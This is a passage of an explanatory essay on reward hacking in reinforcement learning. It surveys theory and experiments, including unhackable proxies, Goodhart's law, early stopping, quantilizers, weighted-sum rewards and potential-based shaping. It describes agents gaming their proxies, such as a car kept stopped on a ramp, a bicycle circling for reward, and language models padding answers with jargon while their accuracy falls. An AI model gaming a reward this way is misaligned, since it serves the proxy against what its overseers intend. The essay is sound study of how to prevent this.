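Their house-cleaning robot example shows that a small change in what the owner values can make a simple proxy misrank outcomes. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms. This is a true simplification, because more clean rooms are always worth more. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is just as short and sensible, but it ranks a clean attic and bedroom (2 rooms, worth 2.5) above a clean kitchen alone (1 room, worth 3).

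Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that a reward function can safely leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any one it keeps. They found no simple rule that settles every case, so in their house-cleaning example a designer has to compare every set of rooms with every other. Three rooms give 28 pairs of sets, and ten give more than 500,000.

A designer also can't freely choose which outcomes tie. Suppose the owner doesn't mind a dirty attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. If the reward adds up points for each room, the only way to express this is to give the attic 0 points, and then the robot never has a reason to clean it.

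### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. If it can also act at random, proxies that looked safe stop being safe. An example is the earlier proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom, when the owner values all three rooms equally. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic, every day | 1 | 1 |
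| Clean the bedroom and kitchen on 90% of days, nothing otherwise | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is worth much more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. Their theorem covers any collection of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Over such a collection, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return.

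The proof works because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures that match a given policy's return under the first reward form a flat surface, and so do those that match its return under the second. If the two surfaces tilt differently, a small step in some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies contains a policy reached by such a step. If the surfaces coincide, the two rewards rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order, and reversed rankings are hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a second proof, which compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise each return. This proof also covers agents with a correct reward but a faulty model of how the world responds to their actions.

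Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom every day and never cleans the kitchen scores 2 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the other two rooms on 95% of days scores 1.9 and is worth 2.9. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when every policy comes within a small margin of the best score, or when every policy is almost free of randomness.

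Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy that rewards only a narrow task will be hackable with respect to a true reward that covers everything people value. A reward must then encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and they suspect that encoding those values may be intractable. However, they caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. The theorem also applies to complex rewards, and they consider rewards learned by neural networks almost certainly hackable too.

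### A short list of policies

Some proxies are safe when the agent chooses from a finite number of policies, which is always the case if it never acts at random and there are finitely many states and actions. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues stated that if at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on a single line.

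Two policies show why the correction matters, since two points always lie on a line. If the owner ranks policy A above policy B, a proxy that also ranks A higher is equivalent, one that ranks B higher is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. Adding a third policy off the line allows a proxy between equivalent and trivial. If the owner ranks A above B and B above C, a proxy can keep A on top and tie B and C.

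The corrected proof finds such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its exact opposite. Every ranking of one policy above another must pass through a tie as it reverses. The proof stops at the first tie and uses the reward at that point as the proxy. If the occupancy measures are not all on a line, there is a path on which the policies never all tie at once, so the proxy still ranks some policies above others.

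This construction is of limited use to a designer because it starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have in writing, and nothing in it makes the resulting proxy short or readable. It is also hard to make a reward tie only the policies you choose. In a world with two states, two actions and four non-random policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth.

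### Hackable rewards that nobody hacks

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if no training run would ever produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict because it includes policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, most of which are harmless. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its reward would undervalue doing so. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple behavior with a low proxy score and a high true reward, because it could appear early in training and lead people to trust a proxy that later goes wrong.

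In 2022 Skalse and colleagues could cite only one peer-reviewed study devoted to reward hacking. In it, Pan and colleagues optimized handmade proxies in nine settings and found hacking in five. A theorem that nearly every proxy is hackable can't explain why they found none in the other four.

Later definitions require more than a reversed pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters, as average speed does with commute times. Optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if the resulting policy gets less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the house's present cleaner manages 1.5 rooms a day, and the two-room proxy correlates with the total number of clean rooms on those days. A robot that maximizes the proxy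 cleans at least two rooms, so it isn't hacking by this definition, although the same proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that, despite the correlation, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never visits, and a strong optimizer may find those situations.

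More optimization pressure doesn't always do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that raise the pressure by increasing a single parameter. Under broad conditions, as that parameter increases, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Some proxies therefore never reach a point where further optimization lowers the true reward.

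Cross and colleagues also separate existence from likelihood. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four settings between them. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong in only one entry, yet an agent that maximizes it causes the crash. Anyone who read the four values would notice the error, but nobody could read the table for twenty switches, which would have more than a million entries.

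They prove a similar result for continuous worlds. However closely a proxy must match the true reward, and however small the region where it may differ, some proxy meets these requirements and still leads to the worst possible state. They construct one by adding a narrow spike of reward at that state. They acknowledge that the resulting proxy is not a particularly natural function, and that their theorem doesn't show how often training would produce one. The proxy is also more complicated than the true reward, so this proof gives no reason to distrust simple rewards in particular.

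### Updating the proxy and limiting its side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies that don't require a complete reward. In one, the person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off.

This fails if the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, because then only switching the robot off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources that it then uses. The person should name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource. Near the current state, any increase in the proxy score then also increases utility.

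In the exponential example, the sensitivity of each attribute is exp(−s). Suppose the world starts at s1 = −1 and s2 = 0.49, with a utility of −0.51. The sensitivities are about 2.7 for s1 and 0.6 for s2, so the person rewards s1. Utility rises to 0 as the world reaches (0, 0), where the sensitivities are equal, and falls if the robot continues. Rewarding s1 only did harm when the world started at (0, 0), but it is the right choice here if someone changes the reward in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also require that the robot work slowly enough for people to react and that it not interfere with their changes.

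*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) develops the idea of correcting a proxy as evidence comes in. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. Readability should make such corrections easier, but the person has to compare all the attributes, including those not yet in the proxy, to choose the most sensitive ones. Updating helps someone who can recognize everything that matters but can't write it all down at once, though it helps much less with an attribute nobody has thought of.

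Limiting the robot's impact is meant to cover those attributes too. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the named ones correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But the robot may then be unable to do anything useful. From s1 = −1 and s2 = 0.49, it cannot raise s1 without lowering s2, so it gives up the 0.51 of utility that updating would have gained. Holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is also hard. Researchers have instead tried restricting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

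They also combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, but only if the robot meets the requirements of both methods.

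## The case that the fault lies in maximizing too hard

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot keeps raising its proxy score toward the maximum, and a third group of researchers blames the resulting harm on this maximizing rather than on the reward. People choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the cases they have in mind, so every proxy is reliable over some range of behavior. On this view, harm occurs when optimization pushes the agent outside that range, and a better reward only widens the range.

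The idea is older than modern machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. If a score equals the true value plus random noise, picking the highest score also favors high noise, so the winner is worth less than its score. Height helps in basketball, for example, but a random seven-footer probably can't match the best player, who may be much shorter. The option with the highest score still has the highest expected true value, as Garrabrant had pointed out in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

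Extremal Goodhart is more serious. When a proxy takes an extreme value, conditions may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people saw it track the goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but this no longer holds at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

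Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits the observed range, like a straight line drawn through the flat part of a curve. They note that people may adopt such a proxy because they lack data or prefer a simpler measure, so readable rewards are obvious candidates for this failure. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

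Suppose the courier robot's owner rewards speed alone. When a person steers the robot, it makes 60% of its deliveries at speed 1, 39% at speed 2 and 1% at speed 3. At speeds 1 and 2, the true reward equals the speed. At speed 3, the robot tips over on corners and smashes parcels, so the true reward is −10. The proxy therefore equals the true reward for 99% of the person's deliveries, and an owner who watched 50 of them would have about a 60% chance of seeing none at speed 3.

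To add optimization pressure, draw n deliveries at random from this mix and keep the fastest:

| Deliveries drawn | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.63 | −5.61 |

A little selection replaces slow deliveries with brisk ones. Once few slow ones remain, further selection mostly picks out the rare disasters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behavior changes sharply as the system scales up.

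Some errors in a proxy do no harm, however hard it is maximized. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which ranks every output correctly even though all its scores are wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies random errors and finds that the outcome depends on how common very large ones are. If the errors are normally distributed, large ones are rare and Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Nobody can tell from the reward formula how large these rare errors are.

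### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues explain why a rise and then a fall is common in reinforcement learning. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The possible points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if the angle between their directions, measured within the polytope, is zero.

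Karwowski and colleagues analyze training by steepest ascent, which always moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. They expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path.

A two-dimensional version with the courier robot shows what happens. A policy that varies its settings has an average speed v and an average clearance c. The possible averages fill a polygon, because neither can exceed 3 and v + c can't exceed 4. Let the proxy be 3v + 2c, as before, but suppose a new owner cares more about clearance and has a true reward of 2v + 3c. Training starts at (1, 1):

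| Point on the path | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Reaches the limit v + c = 4, at (2.2, 1.8) | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Highest proxy reward, (3, 1) | 11 | 9 |

Before it reaches the limit, the path follows the proxy's direction, adding 3 units of speed for every 2 of clearance. This also raises the true reward, because the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At the limit, the path has to turn, and the robot can then gain speed only by giving up an equal amount of clearance. Each unit it trades adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

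A boundary can cause a fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. Here the first angle is about 23 degrees and the second about 11. A real problem has many boundaries, and each turn brings a new risk of a fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gains no more per unit of distance after a turn than before it. The path therefore meets boundaries at less and less favorable angles, so more pressure makes a fall more likely.

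### How often the true reward fell

To measure how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds, worlds with a cliff to avoid, branching trees and environments with random transitions. They drew a true reward at random, then made a series of proxies by mixing in growing proportions of a second random reward. Over 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls that began sooner. Falls were no more common in larger environments.

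These rewards were random numbers assigned to states, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for rewards that people write. But the result shows that the rise and fall can happen without a clever agent or a careless designer. In most cases, pushing to the maximum caused no fall.

### Stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than

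sin(θ) · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction. For the courier, ‖R‖ is about 3.61 and sin(θ) about 0.38, so the threshold is about 1.39. The first leg of the path gains 3.61 per unit of distance and the leg along the limit only 0.71. The rule therefore stops the robot at (2.2, 1.8), just before the true reward begins to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within the angle θ can fall before this point. Under steepest ascent, this point also has the best worst-case result of any on the path. In their experiments, stopping there prevented every fall in true reward.

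The rule can stop too early because it assumes the worst true reward within the angle, which is usually not the real one. If 3v + 2c had been exactly what the courier's owner wanted, stopping at (2.2, 1.8) would have lost 0.8 points with no benefit. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The median loss varied even more, at about 0.1% in the random environments and above 40% in the cliff worlds. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

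The designer also needs a trustworthy value for the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than that value, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. One suggestion is to estimate the angle from expert judgments of the true reward, which may be expensive but don't require anyone to write that reward down.

### More capable agents and handwritten proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested proxies closer to what engineers write. It used nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies had three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average velocity instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope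 error measures the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked how the true reward changed as size increased. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
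|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts velocity, not commute time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
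| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk, not cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

The clearest exploit occurred when the reward was average velocity. Small networks let a car from the on-ramp join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks kept the car stopped on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed and average velocity rose. But the average commute got longer, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

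Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition. They warn that extrapolating from smaller agents will miss it. A designer who planned to stop when the trend turned down would miss it too. They also tested detectors that try to catch bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

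In most of these settings, the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated, even in trained agents that were exploiting the proxy. The correlation was usually weaker than early in training, but still high. A designer who checked only whether the two rewards were correlated would have approved most of these proxies.

The two misweighted traffic rewards are both readable sums in which one penalty is too small. Enlarging the network did no harm when the weak penalty was on acceleration, but lowered the true reward when it was on lane changes. The formulas alone don't show which error is dangerous. But the optimizer can't be the whole explanation either, since the same increase in capability did harm under only one proxy. In this small set, misweighting lowered the true reward in one of four cases, and ontological errors lowered it in three of four.

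The type of pressure matters too. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement appears harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues varied training time instead of network size, the true reward under a proxy with this flaw first rose and then fell.

### Later evidence from language models

Language models offer a different test, usually with learned rewards that nobody can read. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably as optimization continues, but cautioned that this pattern might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. In a survey of later work, Wang and colleagues report similar declines in performance under training methods that use no separate reward model. They also report that as models grow and training gets stricter, models abruptly begin to learn more than isolated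 tricks.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) comes closest to testing extremal Goodhart directly. It compares proxies that reverse the ranking of only the best responses with proxies that reverse only the worst. When the proxy misranks the best responses, performance can look acceptable while the model stays close to its starting point but collapses as the model moves away. The paper concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors on high-reward responses. A proxy can therefore be accurate on nearly everything a model ordinarily writes and still fail when the model is optimized hard against it.

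Some proxies last much longer than others. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps. Updating it realigned it with the expert, but each updated version failed just as quickly. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

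The range of optimization over which a proxy reward is reliable can also be too short to be useful. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and tested it on 84 held-out examples. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the proxy reward rose while true accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, so stopping a little early would not have prevented this decline. The model's outputs had barely shifted by the usual measure. By the end of the run, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

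A more basic difficulty in knowing when to stop is that the reward can rise while the model gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of answers at first and a tenth of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 70%, which raises the reward, but three tenths of those are wrong, so only 49% of all answers are correct.

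Moya and colleagues prove that nothing in the training record can reveal this, even if the record includes every answer, verdict and internal quantity of the model. Training responds only to the verdicts, so it would produce the same record if all the accepted answers were correct. Keeping the model close to its starting point can't guarantee a solution either, because that constraint contains no information about which answers are correct. Auditing, in which someone checks whether some of the accepted answers are correct, does help. In their language model experiment, a correction based on partial audits reversed the decline.

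### Quantilizers

Early stopping still moves toward the maximum and depends on halting in time. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which never aims for the maximum. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses one of those at random in proportion to its original weight.

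The method limits harm without anyone having to list what the proxy leaves out. Choosing from the best tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was before. If cost means the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, each action's contribution to the expected cost can also grow at most tenfold, so

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behavior

The courier rewarded for speed illustrates the limit. Speed 3 has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −10, a difference of 13. It accounts for 1% of ordinary deliveries, so the expected difference is 0.13.

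| Deliveries to choose from | Proxy reward | Expected cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.41 | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| Fastest 40% | 2.03 | 0.33 | 1.70 |
| Fastest 10% | 2.10 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Fastest 1% | 3.00 | 13.00 | −10.00 |

Choosing from the fastest 40% beats both ordinary behavior and full maximization. But at 10% the robot already does worse than the person steering it. The owner can't find the right fraction without knowing something about the disasters at speed 3.

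Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if we know only the average harm done by ordinary behavior. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that this holds only if there is a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Otherwise, ordinary actions that are much better than they look can offset terrible ones in the average. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure maximization gives the best guarantee. If neither error has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

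Carey tested quantilizers on three very readable proxies. The first rewarded a car in a valley for how far right it was, although the goal was to finish quickly. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was the score in a pinball game, where the designer didn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers. Carey approximated a quantilizer by training a network to imitate the demonstrations that scored best on each proxy.

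Full maximizers exploited all three proxies, and the quantilizers did better than they did in every case. But a quantilizer beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and the win was clear only when it copied the top 1%. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

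Long tasks cause another problem. If an agent makes ten separate choices and picks each from the best tenth, a particular sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it would be without this selection, which makes the guarantee worthless. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by applying the method to whole policies, and provides an algorithm that finds such a policy in a reasonable time. How to train a large neural network as a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating one by simply drawing several actions and taking the best.

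### When a weaker optimizer can't do the task

One objection is that people train agents to do things that ordinary behavior rarely or never achieves. If one ordinary attempt in a thousand succeeds, a quantilizer that chooses at random from the best tenth of attempts succeeds at most 1% of the time. To succeed half the time, it must choose from the best 0.2% or less, and then the limit on its expected harm is at least 500 times the expected harm of ordinary behavior. If no ordinary attempt succeeds, the quantilizer can't succeed either.

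In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, limiting optimization would have lowered scores and prevented few problems. They rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks typically steered better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start.

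A supporter of limited optimization can answer that the proxy score is a poor measure of how much true reward is lost by limiting the agent. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a quantilizer may give up much of the reward it observes yet often earn more true reward than an ordinary agent. The strength of its guarantee depends on assumptions, such as how rare high-reward states are. A designer can also start from something better than human behavior, such as a competent policy that people already trust. Successful actions are then more common among those the policy would usually take, so the agent can choose from a larger fraction of them. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the choice of starting policy.

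Designers who limit optimization therefore still need to know something about the true reward, but it is a different kind of knowledge. Early stopping requires a bound on how far the proxy's direction can differ from the true reward's, and a quantilizer requires ordinary behavior that does little harm on average and succeeds often enough to be worth selecting from. They can estimate both by observing and judging behavior, without first thinking of every attribute the reward should include.

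## What a weighted sum does to the features it names

When a reward is a weighted sum, its form partly tells a designer what sort of failure to prepare for. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum ends up at a limit of what its environment allows, usually at a corner where several limits meet.

### Why the best setting is a corner

The courier robot's possible settings form a shape with straight sides and five corners, because speed and clearance each run from 0 to 3 and their sum can't exceed 4. Each unit of speed or clearance always adds the same amount of reward, so the reward changes at a constant rate along any straight line. From any setting inside the shape, the robot can therefore move in a straight line to a side, then along that side to a corner, without lowering the reward. This means at least one corner is among the best settings, whatever the weights.

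To solve the example, it is enough to compare the corners. The last row is the setting the owner wants:

| Speed and clearance | 2v + c | v + c | v + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 2), wanted | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The wanted setting, (2, 2), lies halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 3), so its reward is always the average of theirs and can't be higher than both. No choice of weights therefore makes it the only best setting. With equal weights, it ties with (3, 1), (1, 3) and every setting between them, so the robot has no reason to prefer it.

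### Changing the weights

The owner's original reward, 3v + 2c, also leads to (3, 1). Suppose the owner thinks the robot drives too fast and lowers the weight on speed, leaving the weight on clearance at 2:

| Weight on speed | Best setting |
|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 1) |
| 2.1 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | Anything from (3, 1) to (1, 3) |
| 1.9 | (1, 3) |
| 0.5 | (1, 3) |

Cutting the weight from 3 to 2.1 changes nothing, but cutting it from 2.1 to 1.9 drops the speed from 3 to 1. Someone tuning by trial and error would first conclude that the weight hardly matters, then that it matters enormously. A wrong weight does no harm if it selects the same corner as the right one, which may partly explain why only one of Pan and colleagues' two misweighted traffic rewards did damage.

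Asking the owner about preferences would not reveal the problem either, at least with Shi and Knox's method. Let a be the weight on speed and b the weight on clearance. If the owner prefers (2, 2) to (3, 1), then 2a + 2b > 3a + b, so b must be larger than a. If the owner also prefers (2, 2) to (1, 3), then a must be larger than b, and no weights fit both answers. But the method only uses a question if some of the weights still possible predict one answer and some predict the other. After the first answer, all of them rank (1, 3) above (2, 2), so the owner is never asked the second question. The owner's answers stay consistent, and the method produces weights that send the robot to (1, 3).

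### When a weighted sum can settle on a compromise

The argument depends on the limit having straight sides. If the building's limit were v² + c² ≤ 8, which bulges outward, equal weights would make (2, 2) the only best setting, and weights of 3 and 2 would lead to about (2.35, 1.57). Small changes in the weights would produce small changes in behavior, so the owner could tune the robot gradually. A limit that curves inward would make the problem worse. If speed times clearance could be at most 4, then at equal weights (2, 2) would score 4, while (3, 1.33) would score 4.33.

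A curved limit also protects only the features in the sum. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation service, the limit was curved and the two attributes in the proxy ended up equal, but the two omitted attributes still fell to zero.

Shi and Knox cite an older argument that linear rewards are generally sufficient because the features themselves can be as nonlinear as the designer needs. For example, a feature could measure how close the speed is to 2. An agent with a weighted sum chooses among the feature values it can reach, a choice that Turner (2022) formalizes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. This agent would therefore maximize closeness, which is what the owner wants. Other nonlinear features make the agent favor corners more strongly. Under v² + c², with the original straight limit, (2, 2) scores 8 while (3, 1) and (1, 3) each score 10, so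 the corners score higher than the midpoint instead of tying with it.

A robot's average speed and clearance can be exactly what the owner asked for even when every delivery is at a corner and none matches the request. With equal weights, a robot that makes half its deliveries at (3, 1) and half at (1, 3) averages (2, 2) and scores 4 points per delivery, the same as a robot that always drives at (2, 2).

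Always driving at (2, 2) is a corner of the policy space that Karwowski and colleagues described, where every corner is a policy that never acts at random. Some reward would therefore single out this policy. A weighted sum of speed and clearance can't, because the policy is only a midpoint in terms of those two features, not a corner.

An agent that doesn't fully maximize may respond to weights gradually. For example, an agent might choose between (3, 1) and (1, 3) with probabilities proportional to e raised to each setting's reward. It would pick the fast setting, (3, 1), 88% of the time under 3v + 2c, 55% under 2.1v + 2c and 45% under 1.9v + 2c. As optimization pressure rises, this gradual change gets steeper and approaches the full maximizer's jump from one setting to the other.

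### Bonuses for progress

So far the robot has chosen one setting and kept it. In a longer task, rewards also add up over time, which gives the sum a second weakness. An agent can collect one term repeatedly and neglect the rest.

The documentation for the robotics simulator Isaac Sim compares adding reward terms to a logical "or". If a wheeled robot gets points for driving forward plus points for facing the commanded direction, it can earn reward by doing either. The documentation suggests multiplying the terms instead, so that driving forward earns nothing unless the robot is also at least partly aligned with the command. But two negative numbers have a positive product, so with the documentation's code, a robot that faces away from the command and drives backward also earns reward.

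Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player that earns a bonus for getting the ball as well as a reward for scoring. The bonuses can add up to more than the goals are worth. The slides note that a designer could try to balance the two rewards, but that this is tricky in practice.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, an agent meant to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed toward the goal.

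Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example. Four places lie in a row, with the goal after the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each step between places and earns 100 for the final step to the goal, so going straight from the first place to the goal earns 97. If the reward also gives 3 points for every step forward between places, the direct route earns 106, but a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Each extra back-and-forth before finishing adds another point, so the agent can always score higher by putting off reaching the goal.

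### Why potentials make loops worthless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus needs to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the change in potential. For a step from s to s′ the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A loop shows why adding this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without discounting, γ is 1, and a trip through three states back to the start earns a total bonus of

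[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens in a loop of any length.

In Klassen's example, suppose the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 9. A step forward between places still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Every route from the first place to the goal gains the same 9 points from the bonus, so the bonus rewards early progress without changing which route is best.

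With discounting, the bonuses over a run of T steps add up to

γ^T · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. The second doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The factor γ inside the bonus is essential. Take two places with potentials 0 and 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the designer forgets γ, going forward adds 3 and coming back subtracts 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so each loop gains 0.3. With γ included, going forward adds only 2.7, and the loop gains nothing.

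Ng and colleagues proved that this form is necessary as well as sufficient, since any other bonus that depends on the states and the action changes the optimal policy in some environment. They traced several well-known failures to bonuses of other forms. Klassen adds that a bonus of the required form changes the expected return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

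A designer can still set the potential incorrectly at the end of a run. Without discounting, the total bonus is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so every way of ending a run must have the same potential. If a run also ends when the bicycle falls over, and the designer uses the potential of the place where it fell, falling near the goal earns a larger bonus than falling at the start.

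Potentials also don't correct a reward that was wrong to begin with. Adding them to 3v + 2c leaves the robot's best setting at (3, 1).

### When a means earns reward as if it were an end

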